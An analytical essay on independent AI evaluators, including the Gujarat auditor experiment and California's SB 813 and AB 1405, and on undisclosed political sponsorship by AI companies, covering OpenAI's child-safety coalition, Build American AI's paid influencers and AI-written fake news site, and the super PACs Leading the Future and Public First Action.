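The best evidence on whether companies should choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the regulator's help.

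Plants in the control group carried on as before, choosing an auditor and paying it directly. For the other plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff measured 20% of the readings again.
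- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move the median plant to about the 42nd percentile for pollution. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

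Rechecking one reading in five was enough to make systematic lying risky. An auditor who invented ten readings had a chance of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

that the independent staff would measure at least one of them. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the rechecks and how much from random assignment or central payment, because the researchers introduced all three together.

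Gujarat already certified its auditors and limited how many years in a row one could audit the same plant, but neither rule had made auditors report honestly. A government that accredits AI evaluators but lets developers choose and pay them would rely on safeguards much like the ones that failed there.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A technician can measure smoke from the same chimney twice, but there is no legal limit on how deceptive a model may be, and two competent evaluators might disagree. Rechecking would also require a second team with the same access. Rechecking would work best for narrow measurements, such as whether a model completes a set of hacking tasks.

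Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and few organisations can currently evaluate the most advanced models. The plants in Gujarat cleaned up partly because the reports went to a regulator that could shut them down, and an honest report on an AI developer would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

The biggest difference is that METR is vulnerable because developers decide whether it gets access to their models. It already refuses their money, so paying it from a central fund would change little. The equivalent of the Gujarat reform would be a rule that gave an assigned evaluator access even if the developer objected.

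Anthropic proposed part of this in its June 2026 framework for federal law, which would require developers to engage an independent evaluator and give it an unredacted risk report and their most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own assessment, including whether any redactions were appropriate, and could publish criticism freely as long as it protected confidential information. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). These terms are considerably better for an evaluator than those of METR's pilot, but the developer would apparently still choose its evaluator, so it could look for a lenient one.

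### California's evaluator law

California has taken a more cautious approach. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and a companion bill, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop the application requirements and criteria by January 1, 2028.

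*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) allows the company under assessment to pay the evaluator "reasonable market rates" but forbids any payment that depends on the result, which is close to Apollo's policy. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free of the assessed company's control and can manage its conflicts of interest. It must also set procedures for suspending evaluators or ending their designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor security. Each evaluator must report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but SB 813 does not require it to report its findings.

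AB 1405 covers a wider group, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. From January 2029, these auditors must join a public registry and pay a fee. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the main protections. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Nor may it audit a company if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Auditors may not retaliate against their own whistleblowers, and the agency can remove them from the registry for breaking the rules.

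An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final text replaced these fixed periods with the ban on job-seeking during an audit and the general test of independence. An auditor who hopes for a job at an AI company can wait until the audit is over to seek one, so the ban does little to discourage a lenient report.

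SB 813 changed even more on its way through the legislature. An early version would have given developers an unusually good reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), when someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A bad certificate would therefore have made it harder for injured people to win. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in such a case but does not settle it.

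Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model of verification, sponsored the bill and welcomed a pilot version that passed the Connecticut legislature. The California bill's other supporters included the Alliance for Secure AI, the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Encode and the Secure AI Project said in July that they would support it if legislators amended it. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some members of a new standards commission so that the governor would not control it. McNerney agreed, but legislators removed the whole commission on August 24.

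The trade association TechNet opposed SB 813, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Both had earlier helped argue against AB 1405 on the grounds that AI auditing lacked standards, professional rules and credentials, some of which SB 813 tried to supply. They objected to SB 813 because they preferred national or international standards to a separate set for each state. But a developer that wants to avoid audits also benefits if audit requirements have to wait for an auditing profession, and efforts to build that profession have to wait for national or international standards.

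The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a similar case the day after the August amendments. It welcomed the removal of the commission and the state standards but still called the bill premature, partly because California had no general requirement for AI audits. It also warned in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that companies might feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves in court. OpenAI had endorsed compulsory annual audits in Illinois three months before its trade association opposed this voluntary scheme in California. A trade association doesn't speak for every member on every bill, but legislators could reasonably have asked OpenAI which position it held.

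The Alliance's point about the missing requirement is fair. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, and the law states that no developer has to hire an evaluator. Most of the demand for accredited evaluators will probably come from laws that do require audits, such as the Illinois law and California's new rules for children's chatbots. The June draft of the federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan went further. It would have required large developers to hire a licensed evaluator twice a year and let that evaluator judge whether a safety plan was adequate, which the Illinois auditors have no mandate to do.

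## Sponsorship that is not disclosed

Limits on grants and rules for auditors help only if people know who is paying. A front group hides its sponsor by appearing independent. Astroturfing is the broader practice of making a sponsor's campaign look like the work of ordinary people or independent groups. A company can do it without a front group, for example by paying strangers to post opinions online.

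When funding is disclosed, readers can take it into account. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in its own name that it would give $2 million to a research network on children and AI (OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*), so anyone reading that research can consider who funded it. A shared position is even weaker evidence of control than open funding. Encode and Anthropic both supported SB 53, but that alone does not suggest that either controlled the other.

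In many cases, sponsorship is partly disclosed. A group may publish the name of its parent organisation while the people it pays to post videos never mention the group. Disclosure should be judged by whether the audience for a particular message could tell who was behind it.

### Paying a group that already agrees

Secret sponsorship can mislead legislators even when the sponsored group believes what it says. *Astroturf* (2004), by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, models a company that secretly pays a group with similar views to lobby when the group would otherwise have stayed silent. Lobbying takes time and money, so when a small group lobbies without such help, legislators can infer that it thinks the issue is worth the expense. When a company covers the expense, they can infer much less from the group's presence.

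Suppose a parents' group favours every bill that a company supports, half of them strongly and half only mildly. It would spend up to $30,000 on a bill of the first kind and $4,000 on one of the second. If lobbying costs $10,000, the group lobbies only for bills it strongly favours, and a legislator who sees it arrive can be sure that it cares. Now suppose the company secretly pays $7,000 of the cost. The group lobbies for everything. If *q* is the chance, in the legislator's mind, that a company is paying, the chance that the group strongly favours the bill is

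$$\frac{1}{1+q}$$

A legislator who doesn't suspect a payment is 100% confident, one who thinks there is a 25% chance of a payment is 80% confident, and one who knows about the payment is 50% confident, the same as before hearing from the group.

The group in this example never lies, since it favours every bill it lobbies for. The company's money is wasted on bills the group strongly favours, because the group would have lobbied for those anyway. The money makes a difference only when the group would otherwise have decided that the bill was not worth $10,000.

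Disclosure removes most of the return on secret sponsorship and restores full confidence in groups that nobody is paying. Lyon and Maxwell concluded that officials would benefit from compulsory disclosure, but that the effect would be limited because companies have other methods. A company can openly pay a group to change its lobbying, which they call a "bear hug", or voluntarily reduce the harm the company causes. OpenAI's January 2026 deal with Common Sense Media partly resembled a bear hug, although OpenAI offered concessions in the text as well as campaign money.

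### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would commit at least $10 million to the ballot campaign for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*. On April 1 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the sole funder of the coalition promoting the act. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeats both claims but adds that it is unclear how much money the coalition has received.

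*OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026) is the fullest retelling of the Standard's story. It appeared on the blog of a company that sells VPNs, which people sometimes use to get around age checks, so its remarks about OpenAI's motives need more caution than its account of events. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition as a political action committee on January 8, the day before OpenAI and Common Sense announced their joint measure.

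In February the coalition's organisers emailed child-safety groups about the ballot measure, describing it as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer, where the law required it. In March the coalition's public affairs firms emailed groups again, without the small print naming OpenAI, and asked them to endorse principles for protecting children, including age checks and limits on advertising. The emails also named Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but those offices told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition, and one did not know who its members were.

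The coalition launched publicly on March 17 with 14 member organisations. OpenAI's name was missing from the coalition's homepage and membership page. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. That description is odd because OpenAI was the coalition's only funder.

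Two of the 14 organisations resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third found out only when the Standard called. Josh Golin of Fairplay knew beforehand and declined to join. A nonprofit leader whom the Standard did not name called the emails "pretty misleading" but did not call them lies.

People reading the March emails could not easily see that OpenAI had set up and paid for the organisation writing to them. The emails presented the principles as a community-led effort. OpenAI's best defence is that its support for the ballot measure was public. Common Sense Media had announced it in January, and a recipient who followed California politics might have guessed OpenAI's role. But the March emails were no longer about the measure.

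The Standard also printed a reply from coalition members and an OpenAI executive, who said they were fighting for the country's strictest AI child safety law, according to the French article *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. Their reply defended the policy but did not explain the emails. When Gizmodo published its story, OpenAI had not answered its questions.

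Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*, calls the coalition a front group that OpenAI founded, funded and directed. There is good evidence for the founding and funding, and OpenAI's direction is plausible given who founded the group. After looking at the coalition's website, Lyon, who teaches at the University of Michigan, told the Standard that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". In his model, a company pays an existing group to speak up, whereas OpenAI's lawyers created a new group that then gathered existing ones.

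Endorsing the principles also required little of a group. The Standard found them vague and fairly uncontroversial, so a legislator would have learned little from a signature about how much a group cared, even if OpenAI had paid for nothing.

Gizmodo and Zukas both suspect a further motive, because Sam Altman also chairs World, a company that sells a way of verifying people's ages. Voters should have known about this conflict of interest, but it is weak evidence of why OpenAI backed the measure. OpenAI and its competitors could have complied without World, because the measure allowed other ways to check ages, and ChatGPT had its own age-prediction system from January.

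### Build American AI

Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), is publicly known to be the sister organisation of the super PAC Leading the Future. Reporters have asked whom the group pays to speak for it and who funds the group.

The group has promoted its list of "grassroots" supporters, which had more than 500,000 people in early 2026 and later, by its leaders' count, nearly a million. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details, or roughly a dollar a name. Those who signed up may well agree with the advertisements, so the list is not fake, but it is poor evidence of a movement. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called it "vaporware". Transformer pointed out that Carson's group presents itself as fighting "Big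 Tech" although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which was then worth $380 billion.

In May, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Lorenz had received one of the offers, according to Obsolete, a newsletter sharply critical of the AI industry. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign for Build American AI, also described the campaign's aims.

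In the suggested first-person script, the speaker had "just learned" that China was trying to overtake the United States and worried about their children's data. In an earlier phase of the campaign, lifestyle influencers had praised American innovation. One of them, with 1.4 million followers, labelled an April 1 post as an advertisement without naming the advertiser. The post now includes a line about being proud to work with Build American AI, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*.

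Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November, concludes that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to link to articles favourable to the AI industry, and that most did not disclose the payment. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns were connected to a different group, Innovation Council Action, so it would be wrong to attribute all the influencers to Build American AI.

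In April, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted written answers about a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no sign that Chen existed. An AI detector flagged 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also included a button for generating drafts and settings for an "AI interviewer". The site had published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

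Johnston's evidence about who was paying was much weaker. The president of a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, had shared the site's articles and appeared in one as a source. Novus lists the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston hedged the conclusion with "if I'm right", and Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

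Leading the Future then confirmed part of the story. It said that it had not known about Acutus or used it, but that a third-party vendor seemed to have done so, and that it had dismissed the vendor. So a contractor for the network did use Acutus, but nobody has shown that the network asked for it, and the known links do not extend to OpenAI as a company. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI. Others favoured drug companies, the crypto industry and Republican Senate candidates, so Acutus looks more like a service with many clients than a site built for the AI industry.

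Obsolete thinks Leading the Future was pretending not to know. Even if Leading the Future's denial is true, its ignorance could still be a problem, because a client that does not ask how its contractors work benefits from their methods and can fire them when a reporter notices.

Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts on opposite sides of the debate. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as a person terrified of AI and posted violent images, including one of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, someone linked to the group impersonated its opponents to make them look dangerous, which is worse than inventing supporters.

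It is also unclear who funds Build American AI. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) reports that federal election records show Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, but that Build American AI has said it has $50 million in reserves. Obsolete reports that in June its executive director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denied this, and had already told WIRED that it had given neither group "funding or any other support". Leamer ought to know who the donors are, but he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president, Greg Brockman. Outsiders cannot check, because Build American AI does not have to publish its donors.

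### What secrecy gains and what discovery costs

A company that hides its sponsorship is gambling partly on when people find out. Suppose open support for a coalition raises the chance of getting the law a company wants by 10 percentage points, and secret support raises it by 25. If people discover the tie before the vote, the chance instead falls by 15 points. Secrecy pays if the probability of early discovery, *p*, satisfies

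$$25(1-p) - 15p > 10$$

which means that *p* must be below 37.5%. Discovery after the vote does not change the law. If half of all discoveries came that late, the company could accept a 75% chance that the truth would come out eventually.

The timing was unlucky for OpenAI because The Standard published its story 15 days after the coalition's debut and five months before the legislature voted on SB 1119. Two allies had left, and the names of the other 12 were less persuasive because legislators could not tell which of them would have joined if they had known about OpenAI's role. The story does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much in the law itself, though. SB 1119 still used some of the initiative's wording, and OpenAI ended up supporting it.

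Part of the harm falls on other groups. If the story raised a legislator's suspicion of child-safety groups from 25% to 50%, confidence would fall from 80% to 67% under the earlier formula, including for groups that had never heard of the coalition. Common Sense was especially exposed because the February emails showed its name prominently and barely showed OpenAI's. OpenAI does not suffer this harm, so it has less reason to prevent it than the public would like.

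A company may also want to hide its sponsorship from its own staff. The newsletter Obsolete argues that OpenAI's executives put layers between the company and aggressive political work because researchers are scarce and might object or leave. This is a guess about motive, but it would explain why the company's denials matter even if few people in Washington believe them, as the newsletter claims.

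### What the law forces into the open

Whether people can learn who is behind a campaign depends heavily on what the campaign is for.

| Activity | What the law makes public | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning for a California ballot measure | Large contributors, in state filings and on advertisements | Promises of money not yet paid |
| Asking groups to endorse principles for a California bill | The sponsor's lobbying expenses, if it employs lobbyists | Who is behind a particular email |
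| A super PAC's gift to a nonprofit | The amount and the recipient | How the nonprofit uses it |
| Other gifts to a 501(c)(4) | The group's total income and spending, once a year | The donors' names |
| Paying influencers to talk about policy | The sponsor, if it is foreign | The sponsor, if it is American |

The first two rows explain why OpenAI's name appeared in the small print of the coalition's February flyer, when the coalition was campaigning for a ballot measure, and disappeared when the organisers turned to principles for legislation. Nobody has shown that they broke the law in either month, and a suspicious recipient could have looked up the committee's contributors in state records. But the organisers disclosed almost nothing beyond what the law required.

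Federal lobbying law covers paid contact with officials but not money spent persuading the public to contact them. According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, a 501(c)(4) need not disclose how much it has raised or spent until it files its annual return, although it must leave a record if it spends directly on federal elections. A video about China that mentions no candidate would usually fall outside that rule. The Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to disclose payment for promoting a product, but its rules concern commerce, not political opinion.

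Foreign sponsors face stricter rules. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people working for foreign interests to disclose it. In 2024, according to Columbia Journalism Review, prosecutors charged two Russian nationals under that law over a scheme that paid American influencers large sums. A Chinese company that paid TikTok users to praise Chinese AI could therefore be prosecuted for hiding its role, while an American group that paid them to warn against Chinese AI could stay anonymous.

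### OpenAI's statement against astroturfing

On June 1, two months after the Standard's story, OpenAI published a statement on political advocacy. It said groups working on AI policy should "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid tactics such as astroturfing. The coalition's March emails fail that test. OpenAI's statement did not mention the coalition, so the company neither defended the emails nor admitted they were a mistake.

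OpenAI also wrote that it had not made "any donations to political candidates or campaigns". That is hard to reconcile with its being the only funder of a committee set up to campaign for a ballot measure, unless "campaigns" means only candidates' campaigns. The company may have meant that, but it should have made this clear in a statement about transparency.

The statement was more careful about Leading the Future. OpenAI said that it neither directed the super PAC nor had "visibility into their operations". If so, it could not have known whether the super PAC's network was using the tactics OpenAI condemned. In reply, Obsolete reasonably asked whether Brockman or Chris Lehane, who helped set up the super PAC, had ever told it to stop. OpenAI did not answer the newsletter's questions.

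OpenAI has demanded this kind of openness from others. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the subpoenas it sent to Encode and other critics of its restructuring were meant to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Readers need to know if a rival is funding a critic, and by the same reasoning, child-safety groups needed to know in March that OpenAI was funding the coalition that wanted their names. The company could still publish what it paid the coalition and who approved the emails.

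## Political committees that act apart from their backers

OpenAI cited its lack of "visibility" into the super PAC Leading the Future as a reason not to blame OpenAI for the PAC's conduct. That lack of visibility is also a disadvantage for donors, who rely on an agent with its own staff, methods and other donors to please, and who often learn what it has done from the newspapers. Economists call this the agency problem. The super PAC, as agent, knows more than the donor, its principal, and wants slightly different things, so some drift from the donor's wishes is almost certain.

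Backers accept this separation partly because a committee pools many donors' money and partly because it gives them deniability. A company can say it neither wrote nor approved an ugly advertisement, though people may not believe the denial.

Suppose a company would willingly run ten campaigns under its own name. Each brings 5 points' worth of better policy and costs 3 points in bad publicity, so running them itself is worth 20 points. A super PAC would run the same ten plus four that the company would have refused, each worth 1 point and costing 8 in bad publicity. If a share *a* of the blame reaches the company, using the super PAC is worth

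$$10 \times 5 + 4 \times 1 - a(10 \times 3 + 4 \times 8) = 54 - 62a$$

If none of the blame reaches the company, the super PAC is worth 54 points, compared with 20 for the alternative. If all of it does, the company loses 8 points and would have done better to stay out of politics. The super PAC is the better choice only if *a*, the share of blame that reaches the company, is below about 55%.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, seems to have seen the problem. He told CNN that OpenAI was not giving to political committees or 501(c)(4)s because it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*). But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had put $25 million into Leading the Future, so the company got much of the blame for a group it said it did not direct.

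### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who prefer a single, light set of federal AI rules to state laws. Earlier that year, Brockman, Lehane and the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, had discussed the need for industry-friendly policies, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Obsolete quotes. The super PAC has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. Its nonprofit is Build American AI, whose contractors embarrassed it in the spring.

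The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method, in which a group raises a huge fund, punishes candidates who want to regulate the industry and gives money to friendly ones in both parties. Nathan Calvin of Encode says Lehane effectively created Fairshake while working in crypto. Josh Vlasto, who leads Leading the Future with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt, was Fairshake's main spokesman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, people in AI policy think Lehane picked Vlasto for the new job, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied it when asked.

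The group's early fundraising figures are somewhat doubtful. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026, but its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million in direct donations, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Affiliates may have received some of the rest. But if the network had received the full $125 million, it would have had to spend $55 million in about five months to end with $70 million, and the best-known campaign of that period cost $10 million. A good part of the total was probably pledged rather than received.

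One of those promises was Brockman's. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and told The New York Times in February that the second payment would come by the end of March. The payment did not arrive by then or in the following quarter, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

### The staff objections

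OpenAI's employees had little formal power over their president's private donations. At a tense meeting in May, some of them pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future, an employee told Transformer. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff the statement on political advocacy that OpenAI published that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show the statement to people in Congress.

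Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. He said he and Anna had no plans to give more "at this time". The message became public on September 30, when The New York Times reported it.

The staff probably helped turn a delay in the donation into a decision to stop it. Lovely's headline and the rival Guardrails Alliance both credit pressure on Brockman, but the payment was already overdue in April, before the May meeting. Brockman also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending, so he may have been having doubts of his own. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story, places the staff's anger after the defeat of Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom the super PAC had attacked. But New York's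 primary was on June 23, nearly two weeks after Brockman's message.

Some employees gave money to the opposing side. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group launched in June as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions to counter the industry's election money. Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, citing a WIRED story, reports that seven current OpenAI employees and one former employee donated to it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who works on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000, apparently nearly all of the money they donated. He said he worried that his research would be wasted without rules that hold companies responsible. In August, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) described a schism at OpenAI in which workers had sided with their company's direct competitor.

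Cerón Uribe's gift was less than 1% of the Brockmans', so it could hardly have affected the election as spending, but it mattered because reporters wrote about it. Staff at an AI company can embarrass an executive or leave, so they are one of the few groups able to penalize Brockman for a private donation.

After Brockman stopped paying Leading the Future, the group could still spend the $25 million he had already given however it liked. That autumn he signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement, which calls for work with independent auditors, and by then he may have wanted the safety rules. Meanwhile, Leading the Future was spending on at least 48 congressional races and still opposed rules that "unduly constrain" AI development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance accused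 industry leaders of paying "lip service" to regulation.

Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Unhappy donors usually respond this way because they cannot easily recover money they have already given.

### Does it speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI says that the donation was personal and that Lehane gave advice at the start but is no longer involved. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto alone decide on candidates, policy and operations. Lehane has also told reporters that OpenAI didn't much like the group's tactics. The public filings show no donation from the company.

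Critics think Leading the Future's separation from OpenAI is mostly for show. According to Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted in Obsolete, congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. In the model above, that would put *a* close to 100% among the people OpenAI most needs to persuade. The New York Times reporter Theodore Schleifer pointed out that with personal donations "you can have it both ways", since a company can disown an executive's gift or take credit for it. Brockman made his gift harder for OpenAI to disown when he told WIRED that his political donations served the company's founding mission.

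Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, contradicted the company's account more directly. He called OpenAI one of his four funders, which the company denies, and told Transformer that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, not with him. If he meant Brockman rather than OpenAI, the remark would still be evidence of a large donor's influence, but not of the company's.

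The critics' best point is that a principal that helps design an agent, and perhaps picks the person who runs it, has already made the most important decision and may not need to give further instructions. OpenAI's statement that it does not "direct" the super PAC can be true and still omit any role in setting it up, as the June statement did. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, went further and suggested that Lehane could shut the group down in its current form. That is much harder to believe because the committee's largest donors are at another firm.

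By 2026 Leading the Future was trying to please two principals. On the scale of strictness used for California's child-safety laws, put OpenAI's preferred law at 40 and Andreessen Horowitz's at 10, and suppose that the committee weighs their wishes by how much each has paid. In 2025 the Brockmans had given $25 million and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz $12.5 million each, so the committee would aim for a law at 25. By June 2026 the two investors had given $50 million between them, and its aim should have dropped to

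$$\frac{25 \times 40 + 50 \times 10}{75} = 20$$

Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, although another group that Andreessen Horowitz backs had opposed both bills. Perhaps the committee cared less about money it had already received than about the $25 million it still hoped to get from Brockman. Or the endorsements may have required it to give up little, since the Illinois bill had already passed when Build American AI endorsed it, and Leading the Future praised the RAISE Act after spending millions to keep its co-author out of Congress.

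### Public First Action

Anthropic took the opposite approach and publicly gave company money to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. They announced their plans in late 2025 as a counterweight to the industry's super PACs. The group has three PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both.

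In February 2026 Anthropic gave the group $20 million and listed the aims they shared, including transparency rules, export controls on AI chips and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement did not mention a restriction on election spending. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence a candidate's election. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC side.

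Few people seem to have noticed the restriction. CNN called Public First Action a super PAC when it reported the first gift. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) described an advertising war between two networks of super PACs, one "linked to Anthropic". It counted the company's $20 million alongside Brockman's $25 million and did not mention the restriction. Anthropic could have avoided some of this by announcing its terms in February. But it chose a group whose affiliates run election advertisements, so it was always likely to get some of the blame.

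Amodei's personal gift should be judged the same way as Brockman's. If congressional offices may reasonably treat a donation from OpenAI's president as a sign of what OpenAI wants, then a donation from Anthropic's chief executive is an even stronger sign of what Anthropic wants, because the company openly shares the group's aims. But Brockman's gift was 25 times as large and made the couple one of the two main funders of the super PAC that received it.

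Anthropic is only one of Public First Action's backers. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic, but the group announced that total before Anthropic's second gift. Including that gift, the total would be at least $100 million and Anthropic's share at most 40%. Many of the other donors are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they share Anthropic's goals.

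Anthropic and Public First Action have shown few public signs of disagreement. They might disagree over data centres, which Anthropic needs to train and run its models. After the November elections, Carson told Politico that a Republican senator's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). He was not calling for fewer data centres, but a campaign built on that lesson would be awkward for Anthropic. Preemption is the more serious risk. If Anthropic accepted a federal law that Public First Action thought too weak to justify overriding state laws, the group would have to oppose its largest known donor or abandon one of its main positions. The safety advocates' anger over Anthropic's leaked draft bill in October suggests that such a conflict could develop quickly.

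### What a restricted gift frees

Anthropic's restriction controls how its own gift is spent, but because money is fungible, the gift can still free other donors' money for elections. If Public First Action had already planned to spend $20 million from other donors on education, it could use Anthropic's $20 million for that work and move the other donors' $20 million to elections. If it had planned to spend only $10 million on education, the gift would free only $10 million, because the other half of Anthropic's money would have to go to additional education. The amount freed is the smaller of the gift and the planned education budget.

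Tax rules complicate this because election work must stay secondary for a 501(c)(4). Suppose the group limits that work to half of its spending. The table shows three groups that each receive $20 million for education.

| Other donors' money | Planned before the gift | Freed by the gift | Election limit after the gift | Most it can add to elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $20 million education, $20 million elections | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million |
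| $20 million | $10 million education, $10 million elections | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $40 million | $30 million education, $10 million elections | $20 million | $30 million | $20 million |

The first group was already at its limit, so it could not have spent more on elections without the gift. The gift raises its total spending to $60 million and its election limit by $10 million. Every $2 a donor gives strictly for education therefore lets such a group spend $1 more on elections. This makes restricted gifts especially useful to groups that want to do as much political work as the limit allows.

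Donors can also bypass the limit by giving directly to a super PAC, as Amodei did. A group does not have to move the freed money, either. One that cared mainly about education might use it to double its education work.

The published figures fit the restriction but suggest that it did not limit the group much. Before Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action had raised more than $60 million from others. After the election, Bloomberg reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count. Other donors could therefore have paid for almost all of the election work while Anthropic paid for the education. The group's budget from before February is needed to tell what the gifts changed. If it included very little education spending, the gifts did increase that spending.

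### What the networks spent

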